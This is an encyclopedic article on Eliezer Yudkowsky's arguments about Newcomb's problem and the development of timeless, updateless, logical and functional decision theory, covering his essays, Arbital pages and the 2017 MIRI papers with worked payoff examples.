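# Yudkowsky's Facebook posts on Newcomblike problems and logical decision theory, 2014 to 2017

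## Newcomb's problem and Yudkowsky's position before 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and started the discussion forum LessWrong. Between 2014 and 2017 he argued, on Facebook and on the explanatory website Arbital, that the leading philosophical theory of rational choice gives the wrong answer to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. He held that a rational agent should choose as if it were choosing the output of its own decision procedure, and he called this idea logical decision theory. He and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares described one version of it in an October 2017 paper.

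Much of the argument in Yudkowsky's posts predates them. He had taken a side on Newcomb's problem by 2008 and had a theory to support it by 2010, both in response to a dispute among philosophers that had been going on since the late 1960s.

### The problem and its two standard answers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Under all the rival theories in this dispute, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theories differ over which probabilities to use, but this doesn't affect most everyday choices.

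William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is made of glass, so she can see the $1,000 inside. She can't see into box B, which holds $1,000,000 or else is empty. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. It put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it forecast that she would take only box B. Dollars stand for utility, so the agent wants as many as she can get.

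| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had taken. Learning that she had one-boxed would make it 99% likely that the box was full, and learning that she had two-boxed would make it 99% likely that the box was empty. The sums are:

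- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (In their passage on EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000, but give $990,000 a little further on.) With these payoffs, evidential decision theory favours taking one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than chance.

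Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out. Whatever probability p she gives to the box being full, she must therefore use the same p to evaluate both choices. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by exactly $1,000 whatever p is. A CDT agent who follows this reasoning can foresee that she will take both boxes, and so can the predictor, so she will think p is close to zero and expect to get about $1,000. She still takes both boxes because she expects to get almost nothing if she takes only box B.

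A shorter argument for the same answer needs no probabilities. One act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse. In each column of the table, the bottom figure exceeds the top one by $1,000, so two-boxing dominates. This argument depends on holding the state of box B fixed while the act varies, and a one-boxer can answer that a full box and two-boxing almost never occur together. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between maximizing expected utility and refusing dominated acts, two principles that it seems no sensible person would give up.

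One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards an irrational disposition, that the reward doesn't make the disposition rational, and that it is too late to acquire it once the boxes are in front of you. The philosopher James Joyce presented this reply as a dialogue in his book on causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky (2008) quotes the passage in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Rachel has taken the $1,000, while Irene has refused it and become a millionaire. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse it. Rachel says she does, but denies that this concedes anything. She wishes she had faced a full box, as Irene did, but she thinks taking the $1,000 was the best she could do given the box she actually faced.

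Professional philosophers remain split. Bourget and Chalmers report the latest large poll of them, which had 1,785 respondents, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 respondents answered the question on Newcomb's problem. About 39% of those accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one box, while 31% gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

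Decision theorists favour two-boxing much more strongly than philosophers as a whole. Of the 48 who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one box, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post whose author thinks the specialists "astonishingly wrong". In the post's breakdown of philosophers by field, which covers a narrower set of departments, only aesthetics and ancient philosophy had more one-boxers than two-boxers, and those groups had 14 and 17 members. The decision theorists know the arguments best, so their majority deserves some weight, but people who find the causal argument compelling may also be more likely to take up the subject. Outside philosophy, one-boxing seems to be more popular. When Martin Gardner discussed the problem in *Scientific American* in the 1970s, 483 of the 652 readers who wrote in said they would take one box.

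### "Rational agents should win"

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay is largely an answer to Rachel. It starts from the slogan that rational agents should win. A causal decision theorist begins with an account of the reasonable choice and then explains why reasonable people end up poor. Yudkowsky proposes instead to begin with the agents who leave with the most money, work out what they have in common, and use that to define "reasonable".

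From this he concludes that a rational person should "never end up envying someone else's mere choices". Rachel might sensibly envy Irene's genes if the predictor, a superintelligence called Omega in the essay, paid people for their genes. But Omega pays for the predicted choice, however the chooser arrives at it. Rachel can make the same choice as Irene, so if she envies that choice, she should make it herself.

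Yudkowsky also gives a version with higher stakes, to unsettle readers who have grown used to the puzzle. In it, your daughter has a disease that is fatal in 90% of cases. Box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. He suggests that anyone who hopes for a proof that taking only box B is reasonable has a mistaken idea of reasonableness. The example is uncomfortable, but a two-boxer can keep their argument, since the serum is already either in box B or not.

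Joyce's dialogue already contains an answer to the principle about envy. Rachel says that she envies Irene's full box, and that Irene's choice would have earned nothing with Rachel's empty one. The principle counts against Rachel only if the choice the predictor foresaw and the choice she now makes are in some sense a single thing, which she settles by deciding. The essay doesn't explain how that could be. At one point Yudkowsky even dismisses the need for an explanation, saying that he doesn't need to believe his choice affects the box, because he can simply take box B. He grants that none of this is a conclusive criticism of CDT, and that the hard part is finding a theory that one-boxes here without giving absurd answers elsewhere.

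He said he had such a theory but had shelved it because the write-up was turning into a small book, he wrote slowly, and he had more important books to write. He added that he would return to it if a university would accept it as a PhD thesis.

The essay gives one reason for the theory that doesn't involve envy. Causal decision theorists themselves accept that someone who can bind herself to one-box before the prediction should do so, because this precommitment causes the predictor to fill the box. A program that can rewrite its own code can precommit easily. An artificial intelligence built to follow CDT would therefore alter itself to one-box if it expected to meet Newcomb's problem. If it expected to meet Newcomblike problems in general, where the outcome depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's choice that the choice does not cause, it would have reason to adopt a general disposition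 to do well in them. Yudkowsky wanted a formal statement of that disposition.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky first outlined his theory in August 2009, in the LessWrong post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He wrote it after Wei Dai, another member of the forum, complained that people had wasted time guessing what the theory was. His long 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, returns to precommitment and uses it against an argument that two-boxers had found very useful.

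That argument relies on an analogy with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is then evidence of bad health but does not harm it, and nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. EDT, at least in its standard form, implies that she should abstain. Two-boxers think one-boxing is the same mistake, because the one-boxer gives up a sure $1,000 to get good news about something she cannot change.

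In reply, Yudkowsky imagines offering a CDT agent two contracts, though his version uses chewing gum in place of cigarettes. The first contract binds her to one-box and takes effect before the predictor makes the prediction. She would pay for it, because it makes a full box far more likely. The second binds her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would refuse it, because it would not improve her chances of survival and she would lose the pleasure of smoking. The two problems therefore differ by CDT's own standards, so "one-boxing is just like refusing to smoke" cannot be the whole case against one-boxing.

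The contract argument breaks the analogy between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, which leaves room for a theory on which it is rational both to one-box and to smoke. But it does not show that an agent who never signed a contract should one-box. A causal decision theorist can accept every step and attribute the difference to timing, since the contract comes before the prediction and influences it, while the choice comes after. To go further, Yudkowsky needs a feature of Newcomb's problem that the lesion case lacks and that is still present when the agent is looking at the boxes.

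He finds it by changing the causal model. The kind of model he starts from is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an act, a CDT agent sets the act's node to a chosen value, ignores the act's usual causes, and recalculates only the variables downstream. The contents of box B are not downstream of the act, so they do not change.

Yudkowsky claims that such diagrams leave out facts about the results of computations. In his example, two calculators, far apart, are about to work out the same multiplication. An observer knows how both machines work and which keys someone pressed on each, but she hasn't done the multiplication herself. If she sees a certain number on the first display, she will be nearly sure that the second shows it too, because both depend on an arithmetical fact she didn't know. But an ordinary causal diagram implies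 that once she knows all the shared physical causes, she should learn nothing more about one display from the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown output of the computation, with an arrow from it to each calculator.

An agent who decides by reasoning is in much the same position as one of the calculators. Her deliberation is a computation, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time must be working through that computation or a close enough model of it. In the new diagram, one node represents the output of her decision computation, with an arrow to her act and another to the prediction. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), she chooses as though she were setting that node. If she sets it to "one-box", she takes one box and the predictor has probably predicted that, so her expected value is $990,000. If she sets it to "two-box", her expected value is $11,000.

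These figures match EDT's, but she reaches them by CDT's method of setting a node and tracing the consequences. In the lesion case, that method gives a different answer from EDT's. No arrow runs from her decision computation to the lesion, so the lesion stays fixed and she smokes. Yudkowsky adds that the theory produces mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If the two players run the same computation, one node determines both moves.

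None of this requires the act to cause the box's contents retroactively. A causal decision theorist will grant that the agent's character produces both the act and the prediction, but will say that her character is by now a fact about the past. The disagreement is over whether she may still treat the output of her reasoning as open while she reasons, even though a predictor has in effect already worked it out. TDT depends on the claim that she may. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky supports this claim with diagrams and examples but postpones the formal algorithm, so readers could see what the theory would do in a handful of cases but had no general rule to test.

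### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Dai had not waited for the paper. On 13 August 2009, a few days before Yudkowsky's outline, he published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, explaining that there seemed little hope of seeing TDT in print any time soon. The proposal in it became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A TDT agent learns what it can about its situation and then picks an act. A UDT agent picks a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make, and judges policies by the beliefs it held before observing anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

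EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is how probable that history is if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy once, and when an observation arrives it just looks up the act.

The two theories give different answers in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on LessWrong that March, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. When the coin comes up tails, followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them before the toss. A UDT agent pays, because from the standpoint of its earlier beliefs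 the policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 less half of $100, or $4,950. A TDT agent takes account of the tails first, sees only a loss of $100, and refuses. If it had known that the game was coming, it would have wanted to turn itself into an agent that pays, which is the same complaint Yudkowsky had made against CDT in 2008.

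## The public case on Facebook and Arbital, 2014 to 2016

Yudkowsky stopped posting on LessWrong for nearly three years, though it was the obvious place to keep arguing about such cases. He had turned mainly to writing fiction around 2013, and by 2015 activity on the forum had fallen to a fraction of its earlier level. A list by the GitHub user riceissa, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, has no entry between 16 September 2013 and 2 July 2016. The last two entries before the gap are *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* and *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, so he had not lost interest in the subject.

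In October 2013, Yudkowsky took part in a meeting about MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two young scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. MIRI (2014) published an edited and paraphrased transcript, which gives Yudkowsky's next task as describing open problems in "Friendly AI" (AI that is safe and beneficial), "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". No copy of a Facebook post by him on Newcomblike problems from 2014 to 2016 is easy to find, so this account of the public case relies on what he and others wrote elsewhere.

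Soares made part of that case in 2014, in essays on his own blog that he also posted to LessWrong. He began with artificial examples, such as an agent who must trade with a perfect copy of itself, then argued that people face Newcomblike situations all the time. People act on guesses about what others will do, and someone who is fairly good at judging whether you will keep a promise is a weak version of Newcomb's predictor. In many everyday cases, though, people also have a causal reason to behave well, because breaking promises loses them the trust of others. The theories imply different choices only when that reason is absent, as in a single anonymous deal.

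### Arbital and the name "logical decision theory"

Arbital's developers imagined the website as a successor to Wikipedia, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Yudkowsky was an adviser, as *Arbital as single conversational locus* records. The plan described in *Arbital postmortem* was to start with explanations, then add debate, notifications, ratings and karma, but it made little progress. The team could not find enough people willing to write good mathematical explanations, according to *What's up with Arbital?*, and the project ended in 2017.

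Arbital's pages on decision theory were ambitious but unfinished. A landing page asked readers about their background and how much mathematics they were comfortable with, but the guide behind it did not take them to any further pages. Arbital had separate introductions for economists, computer scientists, analytic philosophers and everyone else, with notes such as "make actual graph" still in the text. The pages are undated, and at least the main one was edited after the functional decision theory paper appeared in 2017.

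That main page, Arbital's *Logical decision theories*, defines logical decision theories (LDT) as decision algorithms that follow some variant of one instruction: "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents LDT as a family of theories that are all supposed to be better than CDT, with none clearly ahead of the others.

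Timeless decision theory, with its diagram of logical nodes, handles the standard puzzles. But nobody had a general method for drawing the diagrams, and it was unclear whether they could represent anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places. Proof-based decision theory takes "my algorithm outputs this" as a premise and derives what follows. It runs as code but gives strange results in some cases. The logical decision theory family also includes Wei Dai's idea of choosing whole policies. The common name let supporters defend the principle while they worked on the details. It also made the principle harder to refute, since a counterexample to one version does not refute the others.

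LDT lacked a general rule for working out what the world would be like if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give. Arbital's defence is that philosophers often treat causal counterfactuals as given, so LDT is no less formal than CDT as they use it. This defence is fair but limited, because experiments can help settle where the arrows in a causal diagram belong, and it is hard to see what experiment would do the same for the logical arrows.

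### Voting

In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky supposes that the candidates Kang and Kodos received 50,220 and 50,833 votes in the last election. A Kang supporter wonders whether to spend an hour researching the candidates and another driving to the polling place. Under CDT, she imagines changing her own vote while everyone else's stays the same. Kang gets 50,221 votes and still loses, so she has wasted two hours. Under LDT, she assumes that everyone who reasons similarly will reach the same answer, and weighs the time they would all spend against the combined effect of their votes.

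Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* gives the reason in a dialogue between an imaginary journalist and an imaginary expert. The expert compares a voter who imagines only her own decision changing to someone who imagines a calculator on Mars showing 5 for 2 + 2 while every other calculator still shows 4. This is much like the example of the two calculators in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper.

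Arbital's introductions also make CDT's treatment of elections look odd. If Kang wins by 8,001 to 8,000, each winning voter can claim to have swung the election, but if the margin is 8,003 to 8,000, none of them can. But CDT is a theory of choice and need not assign credit afterwards. It also sometimes recommends voting. If the right result is worth a billion dollars to people the voter cares about, a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it is worth $1,000 to her, which easily justifies spending two hours to vote. CDT recommends against voting mainly when the voter cares only about her own small share of the benefit, or when the result is not in doubt.

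For the LDT argument to work here, at least 614 Kang supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home must turn out, because the margin is 613. That is only about 0.6% of the electorate. They must reason so similarly that the individual Kang supporter can treat their decisions and hers as one, and they must want the same candidate. This last condition is a problem, because Kodos supporters can also ask whether voting is worth the trouble. If a thousand people on each side answer in the same way, the margin is still 613. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a voter should treat turning out and choosing a candidate as separate decisions, the second of which she shares with a smaller group.

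He also concedes that hardly anyone reasons explicitly by LDT. A reader who votes because of the theory may belong to "such a tiny cohort" that she shouldn't bother voting until more people have heard of it. Alternatively, he suggests, the theory may just remove an objection to voting that CDT had raised, so that she goes back to deciding much as ordinary voters do. Her cohort would then be large again, but only if her reasoning returns to what it was before she studied decision theory.

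Evidence that people think in groups comes from an experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* retells. Hofstadter invited twenty friends to each play a prisoner's dilemma against all the others at once. A cooperator got $3 for every other cooperator and nothing for defectors. A defector got $5 for every cooperator and $1 for every other defector. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Five of the first seven replies were defections, which suggested a final split of about fourteen to six, and the final count was fourteen defectors and six cooperators. (Arbital's page accidentally swaps the two groups.) Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

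With most people defecting, a player's choice would have had to match the choices of about eight of the other nineteen players for cooperating to be the better option. In an election, the required fraction is much smaller. But an accurate forecast of the total does not show that anyone's choice determined anyone else's. Insurers can forecast next year's car accidents quite well, even though no driver prevents other people's accidents by braking.

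### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. On the standard analysis, a selfish responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. In experiments, people often turn down low offers.

Arbital's page for economists describes an alternative and credits it to unpublished discussion by Yudkowsky, though the title of his last LessWrong post of 2013 suggests that he had already aired something like it. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. If she refuses every lower offer, two people whose ideas of fairness differ by a cent will both go home with nothing. If she accepts every lower offer, anyone who can predict her will make one. So she accepts an offer of q dollars, where q is below 5, with probability

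p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would keep 10 − q dollars with probability 5 / (10 − q), so he would expect $5 from every low offer. The extra 0.01 makes low offers slightly worse for him than fair ones.

| Offer to responder | Chance she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
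| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

(Arbital rounds the chance of accepting $4 to 83%, and so gets $4.98 and $3.32.) Under this scheme, a proposer who sincerely thinks $4 is fair will usually still make a deal, but he gains nothing by talking himself into that opinion.

This time nobody else has to reason like the responder, but the proposer must know roughly what she will do before he makes his offer. If he has no idea, her occasional refusals of $4 cost her 67 cents on average and influence nobody. His estimate must also be very accurate, because offering $4 lowers his expected payoff by only about a cent. If he thinks she will accept it 90% of the time, he expects $5.40 and makes the low offer. She could refuse more often to leave a margin for such mistakes, but then more deals would fail. The scheme is better suited to programs that can read each other's code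 than to strangers in a laboratory, and anger or a taste for equal shares would explain the strangers' refusals just as well.

LDT doesn't imply the $5 figure either. Arbital suggests the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing a joint gain, but says that nobody can yet derive a fair split from LDT and that this may be impossible. An LDT responder also has no reason to settle for $5 against a CDT proposer who can predict her. She can refuse anything below $9, and he will offer $9 because $1 is better than nothing.

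This kind of pressure can also work against LDT agents. Arbital describes a prisoner's dilemma with a third button that costs both players $100. An opponent predicts the LDT agent's policy and presses the button unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. Under LDT's formula as it stood, the agent would compare her policies, find that unconditional cooperation gave the best result, and choose it. Arbital lists resistance to such threats as an open problem. The formal theory therefore did not support an example near the top of the same page, in which a computer-run organisation never gives in to blackmail, supposedly because of the simple and general way it evaluates its decisions.

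### Programs that read each other's code

LDT's best results were about agents who know exactly how the other side will decide. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Each program gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

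A program called FairBot runs its opponent and copies the move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. An improved FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent cooperates, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two improved FairBots cooperate with each other. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a system of arithmetic that can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true can also prove the statement. The improved FairBots meet that condition because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. Another program, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, defects against a program that cooperates with everyone, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

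These results are theorems about programs that run, and a causal decision theorist can accept them all. In such a tournament she would have good reason to submit PrudentBot, since her choice of program affects how the others play. She and the LDT theorist disagree about what a program should do once it is running and its opponent has already moved. Arbital also concedes that nobody had formally analysed the prisoner's dilemma under LDT for players who have only probabilistic beliefs about each other, which is the position people are usually in.

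### The case to philosophers

A two-boxer could say that it is useful to be disposed to make these choices, but irrational to make them when the time comes. Arbital's introduction for philosophers argues that the choices themselves are rational, and uses Parfit's Hitchhiker to make the prediction less contrived. You are dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to town if you promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once you are in town, paying can't affect whether he rescues you, so a selfish follower of CDT would refuse. EDT gives the same answer, since by then you know that you are safe. The driver foresees the refusal and leaves you behind. An LDT agent would pay, so the driver rescues them. The driver just wants his money and has no strange wish to reward irrational people.

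An agent who follows EDT also does badly in Arbital's termite example. An honest and accurate predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building to say that exactly one of two things is true: the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000, or he predicted that she would send him $1,000. An owner who follows EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that the building has no termites. An owner who follows LDT doesn't pay, because paying has no effect on whether the building has termites. The predictor has no reason to write to her, since he can predict that she won't pay.

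Rachel, the two-boxer in Joyce's dialogue, would still say that the contents of the box are settled. Arbital's answer begins with the claim that an algorithm can have only one output, so every alternative an agent considers, except the one she ends up choosing, is logically impossible, though she doesn't yet know which ones are. If she has to imagine something impossible, she should imagine it consistently. Just as someone who supposes that 91 is prime should suppose that it is prime everywhere, someone who supposes that her algorithm outputs "one-box" should suppose that it did so inside the predictor too. On Arbital's account, counterfactuals are made to serve people, and no other worlds exist against which to check them.

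Arbital also says that CDT can give an agent false expectations about the actual world. If two thirds of people one-box, a CDT agent who takes that as the chance that the $1 million box is full expects about $667,667 from taking both boxes, but gets only $1,000.

This partly explains how the predicted choice and the present choice could be the same thing, which Yudkowsky's 2008 essay did not explain. Rachel can still disagree. As Arbital grants, she can say that she is imagining a change in a physical event and not thinking about algorithms at all. And if no fact makes one way of imagining alternatives correct, LDT's way needs other support. That support is mostly that agents who use LDT end up richer, which two-boxers have never accepted as a test of rationality.

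Arbital also argues from consistency over time. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that a CDT agent would pay to bind herself to one-box before the prediction. In Arbital's version, she pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. After the prediction, if unexpectedly given the chance, she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. An LDT agent would one-box without the assistant. Economists usually treat people who pay to reverse their own decisions as irrational. A causal decision theorist can again attribute the difference between her two choices to timing.

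Yudkowsky was still looking for harder cases on 1 August 2016, when, according to riceissa's list, he posted *Can we hybridize Absent-Minded Driver with Death in Damascus?* In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in and is waiting there. As soon as he leans towards one city, CDT favours the other, so he can keep changing his mind. Tossing a coin would settle the choice, but he would then wrongly give himself an even chance of escaping, because he treats Death's location as fixed. A Death who can foresee the toss is certain to meet him.

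In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver faces two identical exits and won't remember at the second that she has passed the first. In a standard version, taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Her best plan is to drive on at each exit with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 on average. Under that plan, any exit she comes to has a 3/5 chance of being the first. But if she treats the 3/5 as fixed and recalculates at an exit, she gets a 1/3 probability of driving on and abandons the best plan. Arbital cites this problem as a reason to choose whole policies, because what the driver should believe at an exit depends on the policy she is following. A hybrid problem would add a predictor, so that her policy determined both where she probably was and what she would find there.

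## The functional decision theory papers of 2017

While Yudkowsky was writing for the public, his colleagues at MIRI were working on a case that academic philosophers could assess. It came out in three papers, and he co-wrote only the last.

### Steps towards a new theory

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had the design of artificial intelligence in mind. Nobody can test a very capable machine in every situation it will meet, so they wanted a theoretical reason to expect it to decide well. (A conference accepted a shorter version of the paper in 2015.)

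Yudkowsky had already pointed out that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to one-box if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein reply that this would only partly repair the agent's decision theory, because a CDT agent sees no benefit in a rewrite that comes too late to affect a prediction. Suppose a blackmailer has stolen the agent's original code and is using it to predict whether the agent will pay. The agent could still alter itself to refuse, but it treats the stolen copy's behaviour as independent of its own, so it leaves itself unchanged and the blackmailer goes ahead. A causal decision theorist may think the agent is right, but then cannot rely on self-modification to make CDT agents as rich as one-boxers.

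Soares and Fallenstein propose to combine the two ideas behind Dai's updateless decision theory, which are choosing whole policies and treating every copy of the agent's algorithm as changing together. They could not turn this into a general procedure. The version based on proofs, for example, can go wrong when it assesses a program that always outputs "Low". The program provably doesn't output "Medium", so assuming that it does leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. The procedure can therefore prove that if the program outputs "Medium", it earns the highest possible payoff.

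In the next paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein (2017) introduced the name functional decision theory (FDT). They accept that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, so they look for cases in which CDT's answer seems plainly bad. In their version of Death in Damascus, the man values his life at $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. On James Joyce's account of CDT, he deliberates until he thinks he is 50.05% likely to stay, when both options look equally good. If he then picks at random with those odds, he flees almost half the time, spending $1 on the journey and dying in Aleppo anyway.

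In another case, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free and the man can pay $1 for a coin whose toss even Death cannot predict. The coin would raise his chance of survival from zero to one half. But under CDT he evaluates each city as though Death's location were independent of his choice, so at least one city always looks worth $500 or more. He turns the coin down because it looks worth only $499.

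Some versions of CDT might avoid that result, so Soares and Levinstein add a case that counts against all the standard versions. The man can also climb Mount Olympus, which is worth $500 if Death meets him there and −$1 if not. Damascus is worth nothing if Death is there and $1,000 if not. Wherever Death is, the man would do better in Damascus than on Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. Yet Death always predicts correctly, so climbers get $500 and everyone else gets nothing. The refusal to buy the coin is still harder to defend, because the Olympus case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and a philosopher who already puts dominance first can give the same answer to both.

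### What the name covers

Yudkowsky and Soares posted their own paper on FDT in October 2017 and revised it in May 2018. According to MIRI's *New paper* announcement that October, they had drafted it before *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which came from material they cut from the draft. "Functional" refers to the idea that an agent carries out a mathematical function that takes in goals and observations and returns an act.

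FDT belongs to the family that Yudkowsky called logical decision theory. In its *New paper* announcement of March 2017, MIRI described FDT as a generalization of updateless decision theory (UDT) and a successor to timeless decision theory (TDT), which "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". Because of that mistake, a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. MIRI could have kept the name UDT, but people were already using it for several different proposals.

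Dai also disagreed with part of the new version. He wanted agents to work out the consequences of a decision using conditional probability, as in EDT, but with probabilities that also cover logical facts. But the 2017 paper uses diagrams like those of CDT. In a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Soares recalls this disagreement as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

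Even within MIRI, people used the name FDT differently. In a conversation published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021), Abram Demski treated FDT as a framework that could include TDT. Rob Bensinger replied that it was a name for theories close to UDT. He thought the paper was meant to endorse the claims that agents should identify with their algorithm and that they should not update on observations before choosing. He said it was also meant to stay neutral between Dai's method and the diagrams, but had failed to make this clear.

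The published formula is also a simplification, because it selects one act for the situation the agent is in. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to select a policy, and that this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion disagreed that the difference is limited to such problems. In the commenter's example, you wake in a red or a blue room and must press button A or B. You win $100 if a predictor finds that you would have pressed the other button in the other room. The policy "A in red, B in blue" is sure to win, but an agent who chooses separately for each room has no guarantee that the two choices will differ.

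### Subjunctive dependence and the formula

FDT rests on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. As Yudkowsky did in 2010, they use the example of two calculators, this time computing 6288 + 1048. Both displays subjunctively depend on the same function, because both would be different if its output were not 7336. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, since painting one green would leave the other pink. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, so what a scribe writes down while watching one calculator depends on its display both causally and subjunctively.

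CDT traces causal dependence and FDT traces subjunctive dependence. The paper's two formulas are:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her diagram of what depends on what, x for what she has observed, and V for the value of the outcome. E means expected value, and argmaxₐ picks the act a that makes it largest. The operator "do" sets the value of one node in the diagram and recalculates only the nodes that depend on it.

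A CDT agent sets the node for her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the node for the output of her decision function. This changes her act and everything else that depends on that output, including an accurate prediction. Soares and Levinstein summarize the idea as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The "FDT" inside the brackets only names a node in the FDT agent's model, so she can reason about it without already knowing what she will decide.

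The two formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent conditions on what she sees, discarding every possibility that conflicts with it. An FDT agent uses what she sees only to decide which node to set, because her function's output when she sees a full box and its output when she sees an empty one are separate nodes. In the original Newcomb's problem she sees nothing relevant, so the formulas differ only in which node they set, and FDT's expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two.

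### Why the same agent smokes

The smoking lesion problem can use the same table of probabilities as Newcomb's problem, with the labels changed. FDT, like TDT, still recommends both one-boxing and smoking, because the predictor works out the agent's decision function, while the cancer doesn't depend on that function.

In the paper's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and smoking is worth $1,000 to someone who enjoys it. A person with the lesion has a 1% chance of survival, and a person without it has a 99% chance. The lesion works by making people enjoy smoking, and the agent can't tell whether she has it. Let p be her probability that she does, and q her probability that she would smoke if she had the tastes of someone without it. Her sums are:

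- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Abstain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking is better by p × $1,000. The chance of cancer is the same in both lines.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem is so contrived that philosophers should abandon it. The agent must not know her own desires, and if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. They prefer the termite letter problem, in which an owner who follows EDT pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. If the chance of termites is t, a policy of refusing costs t × $1,000,000 on average. A policy of paying costs the same plus (1 − t) × $1,000, because the letter then arrives whenever there are no termites.

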